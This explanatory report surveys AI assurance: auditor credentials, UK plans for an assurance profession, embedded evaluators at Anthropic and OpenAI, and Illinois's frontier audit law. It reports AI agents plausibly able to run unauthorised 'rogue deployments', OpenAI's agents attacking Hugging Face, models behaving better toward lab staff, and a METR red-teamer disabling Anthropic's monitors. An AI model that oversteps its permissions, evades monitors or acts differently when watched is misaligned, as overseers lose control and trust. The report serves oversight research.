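No single body controls the title "lead auditor". TRECCERT's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor* offers a certificate of that name for €519. The British Standards Institution's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor Practitioner* (2024) describes a three-step ladder in which the first step already carries the title "Lead Auditor Practitioner". At PECB, someone with no work experience can become a "Provisional Auditor" by passing the exam. To check the person auditing its chatbot supplier, the supermarket should ask for the issuer and exact grade of the credential.

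### How many people hold them

None of the issuers appears to publish yearly numbers for its AI credentials, so outsiders cannot track the growth of this part of the market.

The most widely circulated figure for the AIGP credential is 4,000, and people often misuse it. In March 2024, IAPP said that more than 4,000 professionals had signed up for AIGP training. The first exam was still a month away, so nobody held the certificate yet. Two years later Tech Jack Solutions, a website that promotes the credential, told readers there were "only about 4,000 certified AIGP holders worldwide". It seems to have turned the training figure into a count of holders and used the supposed shortage as a reason to take the exam. The true number could be much higher by now.

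White reports in *Caitlyn Tobey receives the IAPP's 100,000th certification* that the IAPP has also passed 100,000 certifications across all its programmes. Most of those programmes concern privacy, and the announcement gives no separate figure for the AIGP. The total counts certificates rather than people. Tobey, who received the 100,000th, holds five, none of which is an AIGP.

ISACA gives holder numbers for its established certificates, including more than 151,000 for CISA and 48,000 for CISM, but not for its three AI certificates. CISA holders can take the exam for the AI audit certificate, the AAIA, without first earning another qualification. If only 5% of them earned it, the AAIA would have about 7,500 holders, more than half the number of people DSIT estimates work in AI assurance in the UK.

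### What the exams cover

The published exam outlines show whether these credentials depend on frontier safety frameworks. The AIGP outline in force since 2 February 2026 has 13 competencies in four areas. ISACA lists 17 topics and 23 tasks in *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* and 13 topics and 22 tasks in *What is covered on the AAISM exam?*

The table below treats each competency, topic or task as one item and places it in one of three columns according to its wording. An item belongs under "laws and enterprise frameworks" if it refers to laws, regulations, standards or industry frameworks from outside the organisation. It belongs under "frontier" if it refers to frontier safety frameworks, thresholds for model capabilities, or tests for severe risks such as help with biological weapons. Everything else goes in the third column, which covers general governance, technology or audit practice.

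| Outline | Items | Laws and enterprise frameworks | Frontier | General practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGP competencies | 13 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| AAIA topics | 17 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| AAIA tasks | 23 | 1 | 0 | 22 |
| AAISM topics | 13 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| AAISM tasks | 22 | 3 | 0 | 19 |

The four AIGP items make up all of the AIGP's second area, which covers privacy law, other existing laws, AI-specific laws, and industry standards and tools. The two AAIA items are a topic on "regulations, and standards for AI" and a task on checking an organisation's policies against legal requirements. Two other AAIA tasks are borderline. One concerns unspecified "compliance", and the other mentions standards that appear to be the organisation's own. Counting both would raise the AAIA's task count from one to three.

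The exams follow enterprise frameworks more closely than the low numbers in the third column suggest. Most of the general items cover practices also included in ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework, such as tracking vendors, controlling changes, managing data and responding to incidents. ISACA's weighting shows the same emphasis. About 41 of the 90 AAIA questions concern AI operations, 30 governance and risk, and 19 audit methods.

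The zero counts are more certain, although one topic in the AAISM outline, "AI risk assessment, thresholds, and treatment", could be mistaken for an exception. A threshold there is the amount of risk a company will accept, such as how many wrong answers a customer-service chatbot may give before someone switches it off. It does not concern whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

In February, IAPP expanded the AIGP's item on AI-specific laws to cover statutes other than the EU AI Act. Some recent laws deal with frontier developers, so a candidate might be asked about one of them. Knowing what a statute requires is still far from being able to judge whether a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities were any good.

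PECB's syllabus is even more closely tied to a single enterprise framework. Six of the seven subject areas in its *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme* concern the standard or audits against it, and the seventh covers general audit principles. None of the seven depends on the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

### What a credential proves

An AIGP shows that its holder once passed a test of general knowledge about AI governance and has since met the renewal requirements. An AAIA shows more, mainly because candidates must first earn another qualification. None of the exams requires candidates to test a working AI system.

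The sample questions in PECB's handbook show what this means for audits. In one, candidates decide how serious a failing it is that some policy documents lack version numbers and approval dates. In another, they decide whether an audit team was right to report its early conclusions orally. Auditors need to know these things, and a company with careless records may be careless elsewhere. But a person could answer all the questions correctly without being able to tell whether a recruitment chatbot marks down older applicants. PECB seems to accept this, because its syllabus covers the role of technical experts on an audit team. The supermarket should therefore ask who the technical expert was, as well as who led the audit.

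In its roadmap for third-party assurance, the UK government said that the quality of the credentials available in 2025 was hard to judge and that no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, issued them. It was also worried about tools, citing a World Privacy Forum report which suggested that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. An auditor who relies on such a tool without understanding it could wrongly give a system a favourable report.

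The statement about UKAS was slightly too broad and is now out of date. PECB (2021) announced UKAS accreditation four years before the roadmap, but for its information security certificates rather than AI ones. On 18 August 2026 UKAS extended that accreditation to PECB's lead auditor and lead implementer certificates in ISO/IEC 42001. PECB (2026) says it is the first body in the world that UKAS has accredited to certify people in this field, and UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026), issued on 3 November, lists both certificates.

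UKAS accreditation helps protect against an issuer that passes anyone who pays, but it doesn't show that the exam covers the right subjects or that people who pass it do good audits. Accreditors in other countries also assess certification bodies, so a credential without UKAS's approval isn't necessarily weak.

The issuers make a reasonable case that some common baseline is better than none. Ashley Casovan of IAPP says certifications help "to establish a common level of competencies". PECB's chief operating officer, Artan Mustafa, says AI governance and audit need "demonstrable competence, not enthusiasm". An employer with 200 applicants and no AI specialist could use a quick way to find people who know what an impact assessment is. But the issuers earn fees from every candidate, so their statements are weak evidence that the certificates are worth the money.

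There is little evidence on pay. ISACA advertises an average salary of more than $149,000 for CISA holders but gives no salary for holders of its AI certificates. The CISA figure doesn't show how much the certificate adds to pay, because its holders tend to be experienced people in well-paid jobs. A useful comparison would follow people with similar experience who did and didn't take the exam.

The other evidence on hiring is limited and mixed. Alan Turing Institute research for the UK roadmap found that assurance providers rely on in-house training for AI auditors because outside courses are expensive and few have much practical use. The research listed the AIGP among existing schemes that may provide some of the necessary skills, but found no clear route into the job. According to Training Camp, neither the AIGP nor ISACA's AI certificates qualify holders for US Defense Department cyber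 posts.

None of the issuers cites a study showing that certificate holders find more faults than other auditors. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by building a recruitment chatbot with ten known faults, giving it to auditors with and without the certificate, and counting the faults each group finds. Until someone does this, an auditor's past reports are better evidence of audit quality than a certificate.

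ISACA says its exams concentrate on core knowledge that will stay relevant "for the foreseeable future". This suits subjects that change slowly, such as access control and audit sampling, but it would work badly for an exam on testing frontier models, where methods can go out of date within months.

### Britain's plan for an assurance profession

The UK government considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance: certifying or registering individual practitioners, certifying the processes they use, and having UKAS accredit the firms that employ them. In its 2025 roadmap, it chose to start with practitioners and described the other two options as promising but premature.

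Certifying a process would mean giving a quality mark to a particular method, such as a bias audit. Customers would know what they were buying, and a mark based on an international standard could help British firms sell abroad. But the government saw several problems. Assurance firms often combine methods differently for each client, so one certificate might cover only part of a job. Good practice is still changing, so a certificate could give a false impression of agreement or discourage a firm from improving its method. Small firms might also be unable to afford certification. The roadmap pointed to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where approval takes six months to a year on average and many companies have opted out because of the cost.

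Firms in this market are difficult to accredit because their work varies so much. One company may attack chatbots to find security holes while another reviews hiring policies, and it would be hard to write one set of requirements for both. Even for narrower activities, the roadmap found too few suitable standards for accreditation to make much difference soon.

Some of these objections apply to people as well. If experts can't agree on how to do a bias audit, they will struggle to write an exam on it. The government partly recognised this when it said it was too early to set up a regulated professional body. Starting with people still has practical advantages, because practitioners can learn a new method without waiting for anyone to approve it, and a code of ethics can require honesty and independence whatever method they use.

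A code can do less about commercial pressure, because the auditor's employer still depends on its clients. Accrediting the firm would address that pressure more directly, so treating professional registration as a long-term substitute would be a mistake.

The roadmap follows the model of the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets competence standards for the cybersecurity workforce and its specialisms. For AI assurance, the plan is to write a code of ethics and a skills framework first, then build a certification or registration scheme on them. Certification would show that someone had acquired particular knowledge. Registration would go further, with an industry authority assessing a person's skills and experience against professional standards. The roadmap suggests starting with AI auditors, since auditing is more mature than the rest of the field.

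The body responsible for this work, the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, started in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for people who work in IT, leads it, and the technologist Emma McGuigan is its chair. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the consortium should produce in its first year:

- a framework of the skills that assurance work requires
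- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering people who follow it
- a statement of what information assessors need from their clients
- recommendations on data standards and on fitting in with other countries' rules
- recommendations on how the profession should grow and gain formal recognition

Several of the consortium's members have an interest in the outcome. BCS called for the registration of AI assurance professionals before the government chose that route, and said that its recommendations "feature throughout the Roadmap". It may now help design a scheme that it could later run. BSI sells lead-auditor qualifications, and UKAS charges for accreditation. The experience of these three bodies is also the reason to include them. The consortium also includes the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that does not sell certificates. Assurance companies and AI developers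 take part through an advisory group led by techUK.

The plan has no visible connection to frontier safety frameworks. None of the five pieces of work mentions them, and BCS suggests drawing the skills framework from cybersecurity, data science and internal audit. None of the eight founding members develops frontier models or specialises in testing them. The consortium could add a specialism in frontier evaluation later, but the profession as planned would mainly serve buyers like the supermarket.

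By late 2026 the consortium had not finished any documents that practitioners could use. techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for an event on 28 September, described the code of ethics, the skills framework and the map of information needs as "underway". It also said that the sector still had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) had said this in almost the same words in June.

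There was more progress on measurement, where the National Physical Laboratory had launched a Centre for AI Measurement to give assurance providers common benchmarks, so that customers can compare their claims. The £11 million innovation fund appeared to have missed its spring 2026 opening date, since techUK's September programme still referred to what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

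The consortium's first year runs until about June 2027, so it is too early to call its slow start a failure. Even if it finishes everything by then, someone will still have to design the certification scheme, write the exams and persuade employers to ask for the credential.

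## Outside evaluators of frontier AI developers

Only a handful of organisations examine frontier developers, and they have built their reputations on published research rather than professional certificates. Some refuse payment from the companies they examine. Much of their work is therefore never sold, so anyone estimating the size of this part of the market has to count staff and donations instead.

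### Size, legal form and sources of money

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It began as a team inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023. It had about 35 employees in September 2026, according to *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), a hostile essay that takes the number from METR's statements to the press.

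METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. Donors' commitments can cover several years, so an appeal by METR (2025) is a better guide to yearly spending. It said that each of METR's three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. The total of $15 million is about $430,000 for each of 35 employees, which is plausible for technical staff who also need a lot of computing power. METR has probably raised its spending since then.

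Apollo Research started in 2023 with sponsorship from the charity Rethink Priorities. It studies scheming, in which an AI model covertly works against its developer, and offers a monitoring product called Watcher. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab led by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt.

Goodfire is a venture-backed company that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Another company, Gray Swan, sells security testing for AI models.

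Two other nonprofits do related work. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), whose founder Miles Brundage led the paper *Frontier AI Auditing*, works on how audits should be designed rather than competing to do them. Epoch AI measures AI progress and built one of its tests with METR. Its *Funders* page lists every donation of $70,000 or more, a practice the other organizations could adopt.

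| Organisation | Legal form | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | US nonprofit | About 35 (2026) | About $71 million in commitments over six months (2026) |
| Apollo Research | Began as a charity-sponsored project (2023) | Six on its OpenAI pilot (2026) | Grants in its early years |
| Transluce | US nonprofit | No reliable total | Donations |
| Goodfire | Private company | No reliable total | $150 million investment round (2026) |
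| Gray Swan | Private company | No reliable total | Investors and customers |
| AVERI | US nonprofit | No reliable total | $7.5 million raised towards a $13 million target (January 2026, as Fortune reported) |
| Epoch AI | US nonprofit | No reliable total | $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving (October 2026) |

The gaps make any total a guess. If Apollo and Transluce each spent as much as METR sought in its 2025 appeal, which is probably an overestimate, the three together would spend $45 million a year. This is less than a tenth of the roughly £0.4 billion that independent assurance firms seem to produce in the UK alone. The total excludes Goodfire's $150 million because most of it pays for interpretability research and products.

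One deal could far exceed these figures. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as an embedded evaluator in September 2026, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's share alone would average at least $200 million a year, about 13 times what METR asked for. Nobody has said how much of the money will pay for people to check models rather than for computing power or new tools.

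### From testing a model to examining a company

Until recently, outside evaluators usually had a few weeks with a nearly finished model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside help: teams ran their own tests, reviewed OpenAI's methods, or, as experts in a field such as biology, tried the model on realistic tasks and filled in surveys. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave testers early versions of the model. Cybersecurity and biology testers could try it with its safeguards on and off, and several organisations could read its raw reasoning.

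Evaluators signed non-disclosure agreements with OpenAI, which reviewed and approved what they published. The sample contract terms treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, so an evaluator who saw something alarming in them would need OpenAI's written permission to reveal it. Several evaluators, including METR and Apollo, did publish after review.

Apollo Research now argues that testing only the final version of a model is inadequate, because a model can do harm inside the company long before release and the risk depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose well before outsiders normally test a model, so even a perfect final test would have come too late. Apollo has a stake in this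 argument because it wants to do embedded evaluations, but the example is a good one.

METR had already tried assessing whole companies instead of individual products. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR asked what AI agents could do if they turned against the company using them, whether they would try, and whether anyone would stop them. It concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) recommends repeating these company-wide assessments periodically instead of waiting for each new product.

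Part of the evidence came from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But if the software had also monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming, it would have detected the plan almost immediately, and current models do much of their planning in writing. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI.

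A test like this needs office access and cooperative engineers, which a remote tester doesn't have. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents is no more useful than giving them nothing, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily."

Embedding staff also creates a testing problem. Transluce found that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with AI lab employees. An assessor working from a company laptop might therefore see slightly better behaviour than an ordinary customer would. Newer models' reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the user.

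### METR's six staff at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The update compared the team to the examiners regulators place inside large banks.

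METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

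The first substantial result came three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October and drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was very unsure of the figure and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

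Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help rival developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

In October, Anthropic had advertised terms that let it redact only a few narrow categories of information. METR reports that, for that assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. This is probably because the work began two months before the announcement. METR's next report should show whether the narrower terms apply in practice.

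Counting redactions is misleading, as an October review shows. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR under older terms that let Anthropic block publication entirely, yet Anthropic removed nothing. The reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they had little confidential information to disclose. METR's November team had much more access, and Anthropic removed much more. It is more useful to ask whether the published conclusion would look different with the missing evidence restored, but for now only METR and Anthropic can answer that.

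### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, describes less access than he promised. It names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own subject and limits.

Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It will test four claims:

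- training did not reward models for undermining their developer's controls
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour
- models have not tried it while OpenAI used them internally
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it

The format resembles an accountant's attestation, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends it for the whole industry. A definite claim makes it harder for an assessor to write a vague report, but someone still has to choose important claims to assess.

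METR will first look for misbehaviour in the models from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed that METR will then test the monitoring systems. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly so that OpenAI's researchers can fix problems. Mowshowitz thinks this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", which would make it closer to consulting than to assurance.

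Transluce has published the fullest terms, so its six-week pilot is the best example of how such an engagement runs. The pilot, described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, covers OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model cheats to score well. OpenAI first approves the Transluce staff who will work on site. From early December, they can use a handful of models, read raw reasoning, and study selected tests and a large number of transcripts. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Disputes go to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also complain directly to the committee.

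Transluce then sends OpenAI its draft, and OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. The committee receives the full version. Transluce will tell the public which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected the conclusions. It will also record its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make the pilot easier to compare with other assessments.

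Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it accepted an especially severe limit in agreeing not to publish results about such models. If that model turned out to be the most deceptive, the board committee would learn of it but the public would not. Access to models before their release was a large part of the case for embedding evaluators.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
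|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Approved staff for six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
| What the developer can remove | Narrow categories, under the October terms | Confidential information, including evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
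| What the evaluator can say about it | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | Whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Rules on conversations with staff drew the most criticism. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If someone not on a list of approved employees contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work.

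Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo would need a statement from OpenAI or a log showing the gap. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal. The rule reasonably protects OpenAI from gossip, but engineers may be reluctant to mention something awkward if their employer will be asked to confirm it.

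Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and calls the four assessors good picks, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise. Both judgments seem right. The assessors see more of the company than the 2025 contracts allowed, and they have firmer rights than those contracts gave to explain what they couldn't see or publish.

### What the evaluators examine

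A developer may describe all these engagements as independent evaluation, but they answer different questions.

| Engagement | Subject | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | Deception, scheming and sabotage | Model |
| METR's review of automated research risks at Anthropic (November 2026) | A section of the company's risk report and its warning threshold | Claim made under the developer's framework |
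| METR's study of faster research at Anthropic (November 2026) | The speed of AI progress and its causes | Company |
| METR's OpenAI assessment | Models from a large training run, then the monitors | Model, then safeguards |
| Apollo's OpenAI pilot | Training, tests, internal use and monitoring | Model and safeguards |
| Transluce's OpenAI pilot | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Company |
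| Goodfire's OpenAI work | What happens inside models during training | Model |
| METR's Hugging Face investigation | What OpenAI's agents did, and why | Incident |

None of these evaluators checks whether a developer kept all the promises in its safety framework. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) comes closest. It agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that can automate research. That finding concerns one claim and doesn't establish whether, for example, the right people signed off each release.

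The Hugging Face investigation is further from an ordinary audit. METR examined the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration after the event, as an accident investigator would. Such an investigation can begin without any framework or threshold if the company shares its logs.

### Can the evaluators be independent?

In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives regard the existing evaluators as too close to the companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR.

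METR has disclosed similar problems. Gyges quotes its statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, and that the ties of a firm's managers matter too because managers control the auditor's career. The comparison is fair, given the independence rules the Big Four must follow.

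Working inside a developer could strengthen an evaluator's ties to it. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go to Friday drinks, and then find it hard to criticise people who have become "almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Bank examiners face this risk too, but a bank can't remove an examiner it finds difficult. Anthropic could end METR's access, so the comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement look more independent than it is.

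The companies and safety officials reply that AI research has always been a small field and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models. These points explain why an evaluator hires from the companies it examines, but not why a new recruit should assess a former employer straight away or why evaluators and developers should share a building. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts, both of which are easy to adopt. An evaluator could also keep staff with close personal ties off the relevant team.

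METR says it takes no funding from frontier labs, and its *Why donate?* calls independent funding crucial to choosing its own research. Gyges objects that METR accepts free tokens, the units in which developers charge for using their models, and that these could be worth millions of dollars. Tokens used to test the company's own model are part of the access an evaluator needs, but tokens used for METR's other research would be a subsidy that the company could withdraw. For the Anthropic assessment, METR used them mostly for data analysis, which falls somewhere between the two. Publishing the tokens' value each year would help outsiders judge the objection.

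Gyges also examines donations. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. He says METR has mostly cut its ties with Coefficient Giving but received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. He suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits he can't prove it. Even so, an indirect donor has far less influence than a paying customer.

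Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. By this standard, Accenture's independence is more doubtful than METR's, because Anthropic pays Accenture directly and Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code. Accenture takes in roughly $70 billion a year, so even $200 million from Anthropic would be under 1% of its revenue. But the people doing the evaluation would depend on that contract, and Accenture wants to keep selling services built on Claude. Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better and that neither exists yet.

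Some evaluators also have ownership or board ties to developers. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so OpenAI's main rival partly owns one of its four assessors. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties should be disclosed alongside the evaluators' results, though neither shows that any result is wrong.

METR's publications are some evidence that it does not only want to please the developers it evaluates. It reported that it had broken Anthropic's monitors, and it disputed the company's position on its own warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) published both its original review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match. Still, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, so nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded evaluator says that a developer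 must stop.

### Too few people

There is no official estimate of the evaluators' capacity, but recent engagements allow a rough one. METR's study at Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, to answer one main question. Six companies have promised the White House that they will bring in outside auditors. If each wanted a permanent team of six, as Anthropic has, they would need 36 people in total, and METR's entire staff is 35.

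Gyges is blunter about the shortage of qualified staff, doubting that he could "start a poker game with METR's relevant staff". Money no longer seems to be the main limit, since METR raised commitments worth almost five years of the spending it had proposed for 2026. It still has to find people who understand frontier training and will work for a nonprofit when a developer would pay them much more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Repeatable tests would help with the shortage, because less experienced staff could run them.

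Evaluators with more access also have more sensitive information to protect. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. A small evaluator that holds secrets from several developers is an attractive target, but each security specialist it hires fills a position that could have gone to someone testing models.

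The proposals in *Frontier AI Auditing* would add to the demand for outside evaluation. The paper describes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The six-week evaluation at OpenAI falls far short of the top level.

### A clearinghouse for evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse to solve the money and independence problems together. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job, so developers would no longer choose the firms that examine them.

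Neutral assignment is the best part of the plan. An evaluator that depends on being invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if it takes no money from the developer. If the clearinghouse chose the next evaluator, an evaluator could write a harsh report without risking future work. Evaluators would also be paid from a common fund, much as Anthropic says it would prefer. If six developers each paid $10 million a year, the fund could support four organisations, each with the budget METR proposed for 2026.

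The weakest part is that joining is voluntary. A developer that dislikes a report could stop paying, and one with something to hide would not have to join. The clearinghouse would have enough leverage only if a law required companies to join, or if an insurer or a large customer such as the government refused to deal with those that stayed out.

Assigning evaluators also requires having several to choose from. With three or four qualified bodies, and some ruled out by personal ties or investments, the clearinghouse might have just one candidate for a job. Developers would understandably worry about showing their most valuable secrets to an assessor they hadn't vetted. Accreditation also needs criteria, and nobody has yet agreed on any for frontier audits. If the clearinghouse set strict criteria too early, large consultancies with compliance departments might qualify while the small research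 groups that know the models best did not.

The memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and it recommends that the government supervise private auditors rather than do the testing itself. But a clearinghouse under direct government oversight would face the same political pressure, and it would control both the money and the assignments. Fixed terms for its leaders and random assignment among qualified auditors would reduce that risk.

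A smaller version could start sooner, with developers paying into a common fund run by a body they don't control. That body would publish evaluators' conflicts of interest and assign a second evaluator to recheck a sample of important findings. The rechecks would show whether two teams with the same access reach the same conclusion, though they would not increase the number of experts.

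## Laws and pledges that call for frontier audits

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor, starting in 2028. California and Virginia passed measures about the auditors themselves, and in September six companies promised the White House that they would bring in auditors, but neither those measures nor the promise compels anyone to buy an audit.

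### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it closely follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which also make developers publish safety frameworks. Neither of those earlier laws requires an audit. New York's legislature initially passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during negotiations strongly influenced by industry, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). Technology companies also lobbied hard against the Illinois bill, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them.

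The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, when developers must start filing a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency. The duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later. The Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits those two duties to a "large frontier developer". This is a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and that had more than $500 million in revenue, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

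The computing condition alone excludes nearly every AI company. A chip of Nvidia's H100 generation performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million. The revenue condition is harder to justify, because it exempts a research company with billions from investors and no product, no matter how dangerous its model is.

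The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which requires the developer to write, publish and follow a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, and risks from models used inside the company. The section also includes duties that don't depend on the framework, such as publishing a transparency report when releasing a new model and not making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

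The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the change as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. Accountants are used to checking processes, and the act leaves room for them to do these audits. It calls for audits consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and for demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. A Big Four firm could therefore qualify by bringing in outside experts. A technical evaluator such as METR has the experts but might struggle to show that it follows accepted auditing standards.

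The act's independence rules bar the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. Anthropic's stake in Goodfire would rule Goodfire out as Anthropic's auditor but not as OpenAI's. Accenture is a harder case because the act leaves unclear whether a large commercial contract counts as a financial interest. The rules don't bar friendships or marriages, but the audit report must list any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit.

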